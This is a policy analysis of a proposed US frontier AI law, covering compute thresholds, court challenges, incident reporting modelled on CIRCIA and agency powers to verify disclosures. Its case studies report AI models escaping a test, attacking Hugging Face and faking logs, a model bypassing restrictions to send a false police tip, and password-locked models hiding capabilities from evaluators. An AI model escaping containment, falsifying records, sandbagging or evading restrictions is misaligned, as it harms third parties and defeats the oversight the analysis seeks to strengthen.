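Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth as many. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training at the threshold costs about $140 million, and matching the result two years later costs about $17 million. The second developer would fall below the threshold and have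 no duties under the act, even if thieves stole its weights.

This gap is smaller than it looks because the leading developers will probably keep using more computing power, so the law would still cover the models that reach a dangerous capability first. Governments and companies may have had two years to prepare by the time a cheap copy appears. But they may not have done so, and some threats, such as engineered pathogens, are much harder to defend against than to create.

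Increases could also be hard to reverse. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^28 and exempted most developers, the July text would not authorise a successor to lower it to the old level. Congress should let the agency move the thresholds in both directions within fixed limits. Until then, the agency can at least say in its published review that a threshold has become too high, which would give Congress a reason to act.

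### Courts and the agency's reading of the law

Developers could challenge the finished rules in court, and since 2024 they have had a better chance of winning. That year, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of generally accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's reasoning can still persuade them. When Congress has expressly left a choice to an agency, judges respect that choice as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress set and reasons sensibly.

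The July text directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for modifications, so a court should give the agency some leeway on those rules. But the text does not delegate the meaning of "loss of control", which it leaves undefined. If the agency announced that the phrase covered a model escaping a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July, and a developer disagreed, a judge would settle the question with little obligation to follow the agency. In the meantime, developers could reasonably interpret the same reporting duty differently.

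Congress can reduce this risk by adding a sentence that authorises the Under Secretary to define the act's technical terms by regulation. The rules would remain open to challenge for years, because another 2024 decision, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, gives a company six years to sue from the date a rule first injures it. A developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a rule issued in 2027.

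### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a law can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement reasonably serves a government interest and is not unduly burdensome. The government must justify other disclosure requirements much more strongly. The main question for a frontier AI law is which of its disclosures are plain facts about a product.

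*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a transparency law can fail. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that they compelled companies to express opinions on controversial questions rather than just disclose facts about a product. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

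A closer case is now before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its free-speech rights and would expose its trade secrets (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on the merits (MLex, 2026).

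xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues on California's side that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could still produce a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country.

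The Ninth Circuit also ruled in November on California's climate disclosure laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If courts treat AI disclosures similarly, a requirement that developers report test scores would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement that they report predictions of catastrophe.

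The July text is easier to defend than AB 2013 in one respect, because it lets developers redact trade secrets. Its transparency reports also consist largely of facts about a product on the market. A developer might still object that "catastrophic risk" is as contested as "extremism". The agency can weaken that objection by having developers report which tests they ran and the results, without making them declare that a model is dangerous.

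The provision most vulnerable to a legal challenge is probably the requirement that a very large developer publish its IVO's report. The report may conclude that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, and the developer would have to post that judgement and a summary of the findings on its own website even if it disagreed. A federal appeals court in Washington, which could well hear a challenge to the AI rules, struck down a comparable requirement in 2015. The SEC had made companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congress could avoid most of this problem by having the agency publish the redacted IVO reports, because the developer would then not have to say anything it disagreed with.

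## How to collect and use incident reports

A developer can plan its frameworks and transparency reports months ahead, but it would have to write an incident report quickly, perhaps during the incident, and often about events that nobody outside the company had seen. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies to report serious cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act has similar deadlines but leaves out most of the powers and protections that go with them in CIRCIA.

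### How CIRCIA works

CIRCIA applies to companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care. They will report to CISA, the Homeland Security agency that helps defend civilian computer networks. CISA is separate from CAISI.

Suppose engineers at a power company conclude at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has locked its control systems and is demanding a ransom. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* and the sections that follow it, the steps are:

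1. The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the attack, because it gets 72 hours from when it "reasonably believes" that a serious incident has occurred. CISA may not demand the report any sooner.
2. If the company pays the ransom at noon on Tuesday, it has until noon on Wednesday to report the payment. It can combine the two reports.
3. The company must keep the relevant data and promptly send updates when it learns something substantial, until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.
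4. If the company files nothing, but CISA has reason to believe from news coverage or other information that the attack happened, CISA's director can ask the company about it.
5. If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, the director can issue an administrative subpoena. The director cannot delegate this decision.
6. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. A court can punish further refusal as contempt.

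CIRCIA sets no fine for missing the reporting deadline. Congress designed its enforcement steps to get the missing information, and CISA's director must consider how hard it was for the company to tell whether the incident had to be reported. CISA must also publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year. An AI office should do the same so that outsiders can see whether it is asking developers any questions.

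### Limits on using a report against the company that filed it

Federal agencies can use a CIRCIA report only for purposes listed in the U.S. Code. These include fixing security flaws, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting the attackers. No federal, state, local or tribal government can use information it obtained only through the report to regulate the company, including through enforcement actions.

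The reports are also exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and filing one does not waive legal privilege. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report or use the report as evidence in court, though this protection does not cover the company's underlying logs.

The ban on regulatory use has two important exceptions. First, a regulator that lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA can use the information. Second, CISA's director can pass on what a company hands over under a subpoena to a regulator or prosecutor, who can then use it. A company that answers CISA's first, informal request keeps the protection, so it has a good reason to respond before CISA issues a subpoena.

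CISA must also review each report immediately, work out whether the incident is part of a continuing threat, and quickly send anonymised warnings to others who may be at risk.

### More than four years without a final rule

These reporting duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. Congress gave CISA two years from March 2022 to propose the rule and another 18 months to finalize it.

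CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late. CISA expected the rule to cover more than 316,000 organisations, produce more than 200,000 reports and cost government and industry over $2.6 billion by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. That is about $13,000 per report. CISA also asked for an extra $116 million to implement the rule, more than eleven times CAISI's yearly budget.

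Industry objected that the rule covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. Companies also complained that it duplicated other reporting rules and collected too much sensitive information from victims, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

By August 2025, CISA had moved its target for the final rule to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). It missed the legal deadline that October. It planned a new round of public meetings for March and April 2026 but canceled them because the Department of Homeland Security's funding had lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held the meetings in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber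 Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). In July, its target for the final rule was September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

CISA's rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Almost 56 months after Congress passed CIRCIA, the law had not yet required any company to file a report. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But the administration had not released the draft, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public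 Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how far CISA changed its proposal.

An AI office should have an easier time because it would regulate perhaps two dozen companies. The July text also avoids CIRCIA's worst delay by putting the definition of an incident and the deadline in the statute. Developers would have to start reporting as soon as the Under Secretary opened a filing system, which is due within 180 days of enactment. But they might have to start before anyone had clarified the definitions.

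To save a little time, Congress could exempt the Under Secretary from the usual White House clearance of government forms, as CIRCIA exempts CISA. The July text includes no such exemption.

### What the FRONTIER Act borrows and leaves out

The table compares CIRCIA with the incident provisions of the July text.

| | CIRCIA | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 72 hours, to CISA | 72 hours, to the Under Secretary |
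| Faster deadline | 24 hours after paying a ransom, to CISA | 24 hours after discovering an imminent danger to life or limb, to law enforcement |
| Updates | Compulsory until the company has resolved the incident | Optional |
| Keeping evidence | Compulsory | No duty specific to incidents |
| Regular summaries | None | Every three months, on risks from internal use |
| Reports from others | Voluntary, with the same protections | Voluntary and confidential |
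| If a company does not report | Request, subpoena, then a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena | Lawsuit for up to $1 million a day |
| Use against the company | Mostly barred | No limit |
| Public-records exemption | Federal and state | None specific to incident reports |
| Warnings to others at risk | Compulsory and anonymised | No duty; yearly summary for Congress and the President |
| State attorneys general | No automatic copies | Copies for those who sign up |

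The July text therefore sets a larger penalty but makes violations much harder to detect. The missing duties to update reports and keep evidence would be easy to add. Without them, a developer could file three vague sentences on the third day, learn the full facts on the tenth and never report them. The Under Secretary can issue regulations requiring more detail in the first report, but the July text makes amending a report optional.

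Under the 24-hour rule, a developer whose model was helping someone release a pathogen would have to alert the police within a day but could wait two more days before telling the government's AI specialists. It should have to alert both at the same time. Theft of model weights should also trigger the faster deadline, since the first few hours may offer the best chance of stopping the thief from passing them on. Congress presumably gave cyberattack victims 72 hours because their staff are busy and early accounts are often wrong. A two-line alert, followed by a proper report on the third day, would largely address both problems.

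The quarterly summaries, which have no equivalent in CIRCIA, would give the Under Secretary something to check the incident reports against. If a summary mentioned that a model had repeatedly bypassed its monitoring, and the developer had filed no incident report that quarter, staff would know to ask why, although the July text does not oblige the developer to answer.

State attorneys general who signed up would receive developers' incident reports, the public's reports and the quarterly summaries. This would let a state act when federal officials did not. But if 30 states signed up, there would be 30 more copies of sensitive reports, such as one describing a weakness in how a developer guards its model weights. State public-records laws might also apply to those copies, because the July text, unlike CIRCIA, does not override those laws.

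Some developers may fall under both laws, since CISA's proposal would cover many larger technology companies. A theft of weights could require reports to two federal agencies within the same 72 hours. CIRCIA excuses a company from filing with CISA if the company sends substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The Under Secretary should reach that agreement with CISA before the filing system opens.

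### Protecting people and companies that report

An incident is not itself a violation under the July text, but large developers must follow their own frameworks, and many incidents would be evidence that they had not. If a developer commits in its framework to testing dangerous models without internet access, reporting that a model got online comes close to admitting a violation. The developer's lawyers would then have a strong reason to decide that a doubtful event did not count as an incident.

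Even so, Congress should not copy CIRCIA's ban on using reports for regulation. A full ban would keep the office from acting on some of its best evidence. Most companies that report to CISA will be victims of someone else's crime, whereas a developer may have caused the incident it is reporting. CIRCIA also generally separates the agency that receives reports from the agencies that regulate, and the Under Secretary would do both.

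A narrower protection would work better. If a developer filed a prompt, complete and honest report, the Attorney General could not use the report as evidence in a penalty case, but could still use the underlying logs and witnesses. The Under Secretary could still use the report to order an assessment or warn other developers. A developer that filed late or left out something important would lose the protection. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days. Some developers would avoid fines they deserved, but the government would probably learn about more of their mistakes.

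Employees need protection more than companies do, because they may be the only people outside management who know about an incident. They could report it through the July text's public channel, but nothing in the bill stops their employer from firing them for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, praises the June draft's whistleblower provisions, which covered the whole industry and which employees could not sign away. Congress should restore them, as the essay recommends. The office should also accept anonymous reports and remove identifying details before it forwards anything to the states.

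### Near misses and what a developer should have known

The November revision would extend reporting to near misses and add a "should have known" standard. Both are improvements, but their effect will depend heavily on the wording of the full text.

A near miss is worth reporting because the same failure may do damage next time. But near misses are hard to define, because people can imagine almost any software bug leading to a disaster. Nuclear regulation has a usable test. Reactor operators must report conditions that could have stopped certain safety systems from working, even if nobody needed those systems at the time. For AI, a near miss could be any event in which a safeguard named in the developer's framework failed and only luck or another safeguard prevented a critical safety incident.

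The volume of near-miss reports should be manageable. If 21 large developers each reported 50 near misses a year and staff spent four hours on each, the work would take 4,200 hours a year. That would require just under three full-time employees, assuming each has about 1,500 hours a year left after leave, training and meetings. Developers could send most near misses in a monthly batch and report only the serious ones within the 72-hour deadline.

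The "should have known" standard matters because it could affect when the reporting clock starts. CIRCIA's 72 hours run from when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The July text's 72 hours run from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so a developer that had the facts could not gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, but it could gain time by not looking for them. If the new standard applies to the reporting clock, as seems likely, the clock would start when a reasonably careful developer would have found out.

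Developers could fairly object that incidents look obvious in hindsight. The framework rules could reduce the guesswork by requiring each developer to state how soon it will review the logs of models that can act on outside systems. A company that promised to review them within a week but took two months would then have little defence.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, and California's emergency office decided that state law did not require a report. The U.S. House bill would probably require one, because under the July text loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. Models that leave their test environment and attack another company without their developer's knowledge are out of control in the ordinary sense of the words. OpenAI could answer that it could still shut them down and that the test was meant to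 involve hacking. Because the bill does not define loss of control, a court might have to decide.

Outside investigators later found the faked activity logs and secret messages, which would also support a report under the deception category. However, the July text has the same disputed condition about catastrophic risk as California's law.

Congress could settle part of the argument by borrowing from CIRCIA, which excludes good-faith hacking that a system's owner has specifically requested. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had nothing to report while its models attacked its own test machines. The exclusion would have ended when the models reached Hugging Face, which had not requested any hacking. Because of the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI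 containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment standard would also help with reporting, because Congress could define loss of control as a breach of that standard.

The 72-hour reporting period would most likely have started when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own testing, days after Hugging Face stopped it. Under the November revision, the government could argue for an earlier date, since OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because the attack put nobody in imminent physical danger. Hugging Face could have used the public channel before OpenAI knew about the attack, even without knowing whose models were responsible.

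The Under Secretary would have had to review OpenAI's report and could then have ordered an extra assessment by an IVO, because OpenAI easily qualifies as a very large developer. The IVO would have a right to see OpenAI's records and interview its staff, which is far more than California's emergency office could demand. If OpenAI's regular IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days. Neither the extra assessment nor this notice would be possible until the office had licensed an IVO. Before then, the office's staff could ask OpenAI for its logs but could not require it to provide them.

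An emergency order would have been hard to justify once the attack was over, unless the Secretary of Commerce found that the models still posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The other case is much less serious but harder to classify. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

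Anthropic would probably not have had to report this under the July text. Haiku is its line of smaller models, and if this one took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the incident rules would not apply to it. Even if they did apply, the incident involved no stolen weights and no catastrophe. The deception category covers only models that deceive their own developer, and this one misled the police. The remaining category, loss of control, arguably covers a model that gets round restrictions to act on a stranger's website, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that filling in one web form does not count as loss of control.

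If the tip did count, the reporting period would have started when Anthropic learned what had happened, not in July, so the company could have taken nearly two months to notice and still met the deadline. Under a "should have known" standard, the start date would depend on how soon a careful developer would have checked the logs. The near-miss rule might not help, because a false police tip is hard to describe as almost a catastrophe.

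Without a reportable incident, the Under Secretary could still have asked Anthropic for an explanation. Anthropic is also large enough to count as a very large developer, so the office could have ordered an IVO assessment if it thought the wider set of incidents showed a significant change in risk. The office could not have fined the company or obtained its logs directly.

Congress should require developers to submit a list every three months of all unauthorised actions their models took on outside systems, with the date of each action and the date the developer discovered it. Requiring a 72-hour report for every web form a model submits without authorisation would be excessive. But several cases of a model working around restrictions on real websites would interest a regulator, especially if the developer took weeks to notice. Staff could use the dates to see which developers were slow to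 notice what their models were doing.

### How AI incidents differ from cyberattacks

CISA has to prepare for roughly 20,000 reports a year from companies it mostly does not know. An AI office might get a few dozen, and could get to know the safety staff at every large developer. It could therefore define incidents broadly and follow up each serious report with a call the same day. It would have too few cases for reliable statistics, so it would learn more by studying individual incidents closely.

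A good form would make the cases easier to compare. Mascellino reports that CISA's new form, introduced in November, describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue security staff already use. CISA hopes this will help it recognise separate incidents as parts of one campaign. The AI office would probably have to write its own catalogue of model misbehaviour. At a minimum, the form should have fields for which model was involved, what it had access to, which safeguard failed, who noticed and when the first sign appeared in the logs.

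AI incidents will be harder to define than cyberattacks. A company knows it has been attacked when an intruder locks its files. But even experts with all the logs can disagree about whether a model deceived its developer or made a mistake and described it incorrectly. The office should publish worked examples, including cases that developers don't need to report, and answer developers' questions about borderline events within a day. It should keep a record of those questions to see where the definitions are failing.

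Many AI incidents are visible only to the developer, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Outsiders can learn of cyberattacks because ransomware gangs boast about their victims and customers notice when a hospital's systems go down. Hugging Face saw the July attack because it was the target, but it could not have seen the faked logs inside OpenAI. CISA can question a company that has not reported an incident only if it has some reason to believe one occurred, and an AI office would often have no such reason.

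A developer with poor monitoring would discover and report fewer incidents, which could make it look safer than a more careful rival. The office should therefore treat a year without reports from a large developer as a reason to examine that developer's monitoring. To do that, it would need the power to inspect logs without evidence of a particular incident.

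## What powers would let the agency check a disclosure

An agency's powers to check a disclosure range from sending a written question that the company doesn't have to answer to having government engineers test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Inspecting a developer's logs without evidence of an incident is one of the stronger powers. Stronger powers expose some false statements that weaker ones miss, but they cost more and are more intrusive.

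Suppose a developer states in a transparency report that it ran a biological weapons test 500 times on the version of a model it was about to release, and that the model completed 12% of the tasks. The report also says that the developer's filters block requests for this kind of help. The developer might have run the test only 50 times, left out an earlier score of 26%, tested an older version, or described filters that anyone can bypass. Even if every number is accurate, the model could be capable of far more than the test showed.

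| Power | What it could expose | What it would probably miss | In the July text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Honest mistakes and gaps | Anything the developer wants to hide | Needs no special authority |
| Compulsory written answers | Omitted results, such as the 26% score | A false answer that matches the false report | Only as part of required filings |
| Subpoena for records and testimony | Missing test runs, tests on the wrong version, warnings from staff | Facts that nobody recorded accurately | No |
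| Site visit | Daily practice that differs from written policy | Dangerous abilities that the developer's own tests missed | No |
| Testing through the normal interface | Weak filters, undisclosed features | Unreleased models, abilities behind the filters | No more than any customer has |
| Deeper access to models and training records | Understated abilities, training on the test itself | Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions | No |

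### Letters, written answers and subpoenas

A developer can ignore a letter from the office, but lying in reply is risky because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully give a government agency a materially false statement. A report on a company's own website may not count as a statement to the government, so the office could help deter false reporting just by asking each developer to confirm its main figures in writing.

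Compulsory questions are better at exposing a misleading selection of results. If the office could order the developer in the example to list every run of the test on any version of the model, the developer would have to reveal the 26% score or lie about it directly. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask questions like this by ordering companies to file special reports, even when it does not suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft about their AI investments and partnerships. The FTC usually sends these orders to fewer than ten companies, which avoids the need for White House clearance. An AI office that questioned every large developer at once would need that clearance.

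Lawyers usually draft a developer's written answers and may have weeks to do it. A subpoena gets the agency the records behind those answers, including test logs, messages between engineers, and the digital fingerprints of the tested files. If the developer tested an older version of the model, those fingerprints won't match the released version's. Testimony under oath can establish why a team repeated a test after a bad score.

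Investigators still have to know roughly what to ask for. Companies often have lawyers run internal investigations of serious incidents, and legal privilege generally protects what employees tell those lawyers, but not the original logs. The logs may also be wrong. OpenAI's models faked parts of their activity logs during the July attack on Hugging Face, so an investigator with authentic copies could still have read a false account. Checking that account would have required records the models could not alter, such as Hugging Face's own.

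### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios also reported Anthropic's view that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

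In such cases, the FTC usually issues a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. The FTC has to describe in the demand the conduct it is investigating and the law the company may have broken. The company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, generally within 20 days. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

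The federal government can already compel much of what an AI regulator would want to see, but only as part of a consumer protection case. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. It would have a weaker legal basis for demanding weapons test results for a model the company had never sold or advertised.

Broad demands can also serve as punishment, because answering one may take months of lawyers' and engineers' time. The FTC's questions may be reasonable, but Anthropic has been in a public dispute with the administration, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can remove the commissioners at will. Courts can sometimes stop an abusive demand. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked one that the FTC sent to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed.

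An AI office with subpoena power would raise the same worry. Congress could reduce it by requiring a senior official to sign each demand and state which disclosure the office doubts.

### Site visits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect.

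Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss a false disclosure if they don't check the facts themselves. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The previous autumn the operator had persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let it postpone a shutdown for inspection, partly by making false written statements about its earlier checks of the lid. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, but they had not checked the lid's condition themselves. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

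An inspector at an AI company could make the mistake of attending safety meetings and never opening the raw test data. The inspector's most useful power would be choosing which records to examine. Suppose 2% of a model's internal sessions contain an undisclosed monitoring failure. If the inspector reads 200 sessions picked at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If only one session in 1,000 contains a failure, the chance falls to about 18%, and the inspector would need either a much larger sample or software to search the logs.

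Site visits could also check whether a developer's staff work the way the developer promised. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to reviewing monitoring alerts within a week, but a visitor might find thousands of unread ones.

Placing two inspectors at each of six very large developers would cost about $3.6 million a year, at $300,000 per inspector. They might not need to be on site all the time, because a developer's engineers and computers are spread over many places. Read-only access to the systems that store test results and monitoring alerts would often be more useful to them than working on site.

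### Testing the model

Anyone with a subscription can try a released model, so the office could check some claims about filters cheaply. It would have to use ordinary accounts under other names, or the developer might recognise the tester and provide a more cautious version of the model. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Developers also ban customers who keep asking for help with weapons, so Congress should protect the office's test accounts from such bans.

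The office can learn nothing through the normal interface about a model that the developer uses only in-house. The interface is also a poor way to measure what a released model could do if someone removed its safeguards, as a thief would after stealing the weights. To measure that, the office needs a version without filters or the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

The agency may also need to train the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models looked weak, but training on a small number of good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. A developer that reported only results from ordinary prompts could therefore publish accurate scores and still badly understate the danger. Training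 records would help the agency check whether a developer had trained a model on the questions in a safety test, which can make the model look safer than it is.

Even with full access, testers cannot prove that a model will never behave in a certain way. It may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or misbehave only in situations that nobody thought to try.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU market, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Before requesting access to the model, it can hold a structured discussion with the company about its internal testing. It can then ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including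 source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how often it will need to go beyond questions, or whether developers will fight demands for deeper access. But asking questions first is sensible, because most doubts about a disclosure can be resolved without testing a model, and developers know that evasive answers may lead to a test.

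### What the July text leaves out

The July text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the government no power to issue subpoenas, carry out inspections or test models. The Under Secretary also cannot require a single developer to answer a question about an unusual score.

The office's best access would come through the IVOs that assess very large developers. It could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or follow up on a significant change in risk. But even with the IVO's supporting material, the office would see only what the IVO had chosen to collect.

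The Under Secretary could partly avoid this problem through the rules that set minimum requirements for assessments. Those rules could require every IVO to collect all scores on certain tests, including discarded ones, and a random sample of monitoring logs. The office could then request that material. This would give it something close to an inspection power, but only over the largest companies and only after it had licensed an IVO.

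This part of the bill seems to contain a drafting error. Its list of subsections that a very large developer can be fined for violating omits the one that gives the government access to supporting material. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for turning away its IVO but would face no fine under the same provision for turning away the Under Secretary, although the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. The drafters may have cited the wrong letter, because the list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which places no duty on developers.

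The missing powers would also weaken emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for judging imminent catastrophic risk, the department must apply them to the developer's model before the Secretary can make the finding required for a final order. But the July text does not give the department access to the model for this purpose. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, so a developer could weaken the Secretary's case by refusing to cooperate. The text also creates a bad incentive, because the Secretary could avoid the assessment by never publishing any methods.

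States could not fill the gap with their own AI laws, because the preemption clause covers requirements to give outside assessors access to models, weights, training data or source code. The federal office responsible for AI security could not subpoena OpenAI, though California's Attorney General probably still could under general consumer protection law.

The June draft that the sponsors circulated in the U.S. House of Representatives gave CAISI no stronger power under these duties. CAISI was to assess AI systems using public information, information that companies volunteered, and the IVOs' reports. The full text of the November revision may go further.

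At a minimum, Congress should let the office compel written answers, records and testimony from every frontier developer, including those in the bottom tier. Unlike CIRCIA's subpoena, this power should not depend on a suspected incident, because most false statements in a transparency report would be unrelated to any incident.

### When the agency would need a judge

The Constitution places few limits on such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order against illegal pricing practices. The Court held that an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Congress must have authorised the inquiry, and the demand must be reasonably specific and relevant to it. An AI office with subpoena power could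 therefore question a developer that had reported no incidents for a year, even if the office had no evidence that the developer was hiding one.

The company must have a chance to object before it is punished for refusing the agency's demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand was lawful. The Court suggested a simple remedy: police could use an administrative subpoena, which the owner could challenge. Police who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. An AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs while a court considered its objection.

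An agency usually needs a warrant to enter a company's premises without consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to let a workplace safety inspector search its working area. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, but it made the warrant fairly easy to get. The safety agency could show a judge that it had picked the business under a neutral plan, such as a schedule based on the number of workers in each industry, and did not need evidence of a violation there. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so an agency can still make a surprise visit.

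The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *Patel* it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. Supporters of AI inspections could argue that frontier models are more dangerous than junkyards, and the Court noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. But frontier AI has almost no history of federal regulation, and the justices warned against widening a narrow exception until it becomes the rule. Congress would be safer requiring warrants from the start, except in an emergency. It could also make consent to inspection a condition of registration, much as nuclear operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licences, though a developer might challenge that condition too.

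The extra assessments in the July text may need a similar safeguard. Courts sometimes treat a private party that searches on the government's orders as part of the government. An IVO that the Under Secretary sends into a developer's systems might qualify, and the developer could face daily fines as soon as it refused. Congress should give the developer a few days to ask a judge to narrow the assessment before the fines start.

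### Testing without taking the weights

Developers have a serious objection to the strongest powers. Storing a model's weights in a government building gives foreign intelligence services another copy to steal, and the government has a poor record of protecting sensitive files. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. A thief who got the weights of a leading model could run it without filters or monitoring, and nobody could take it back.

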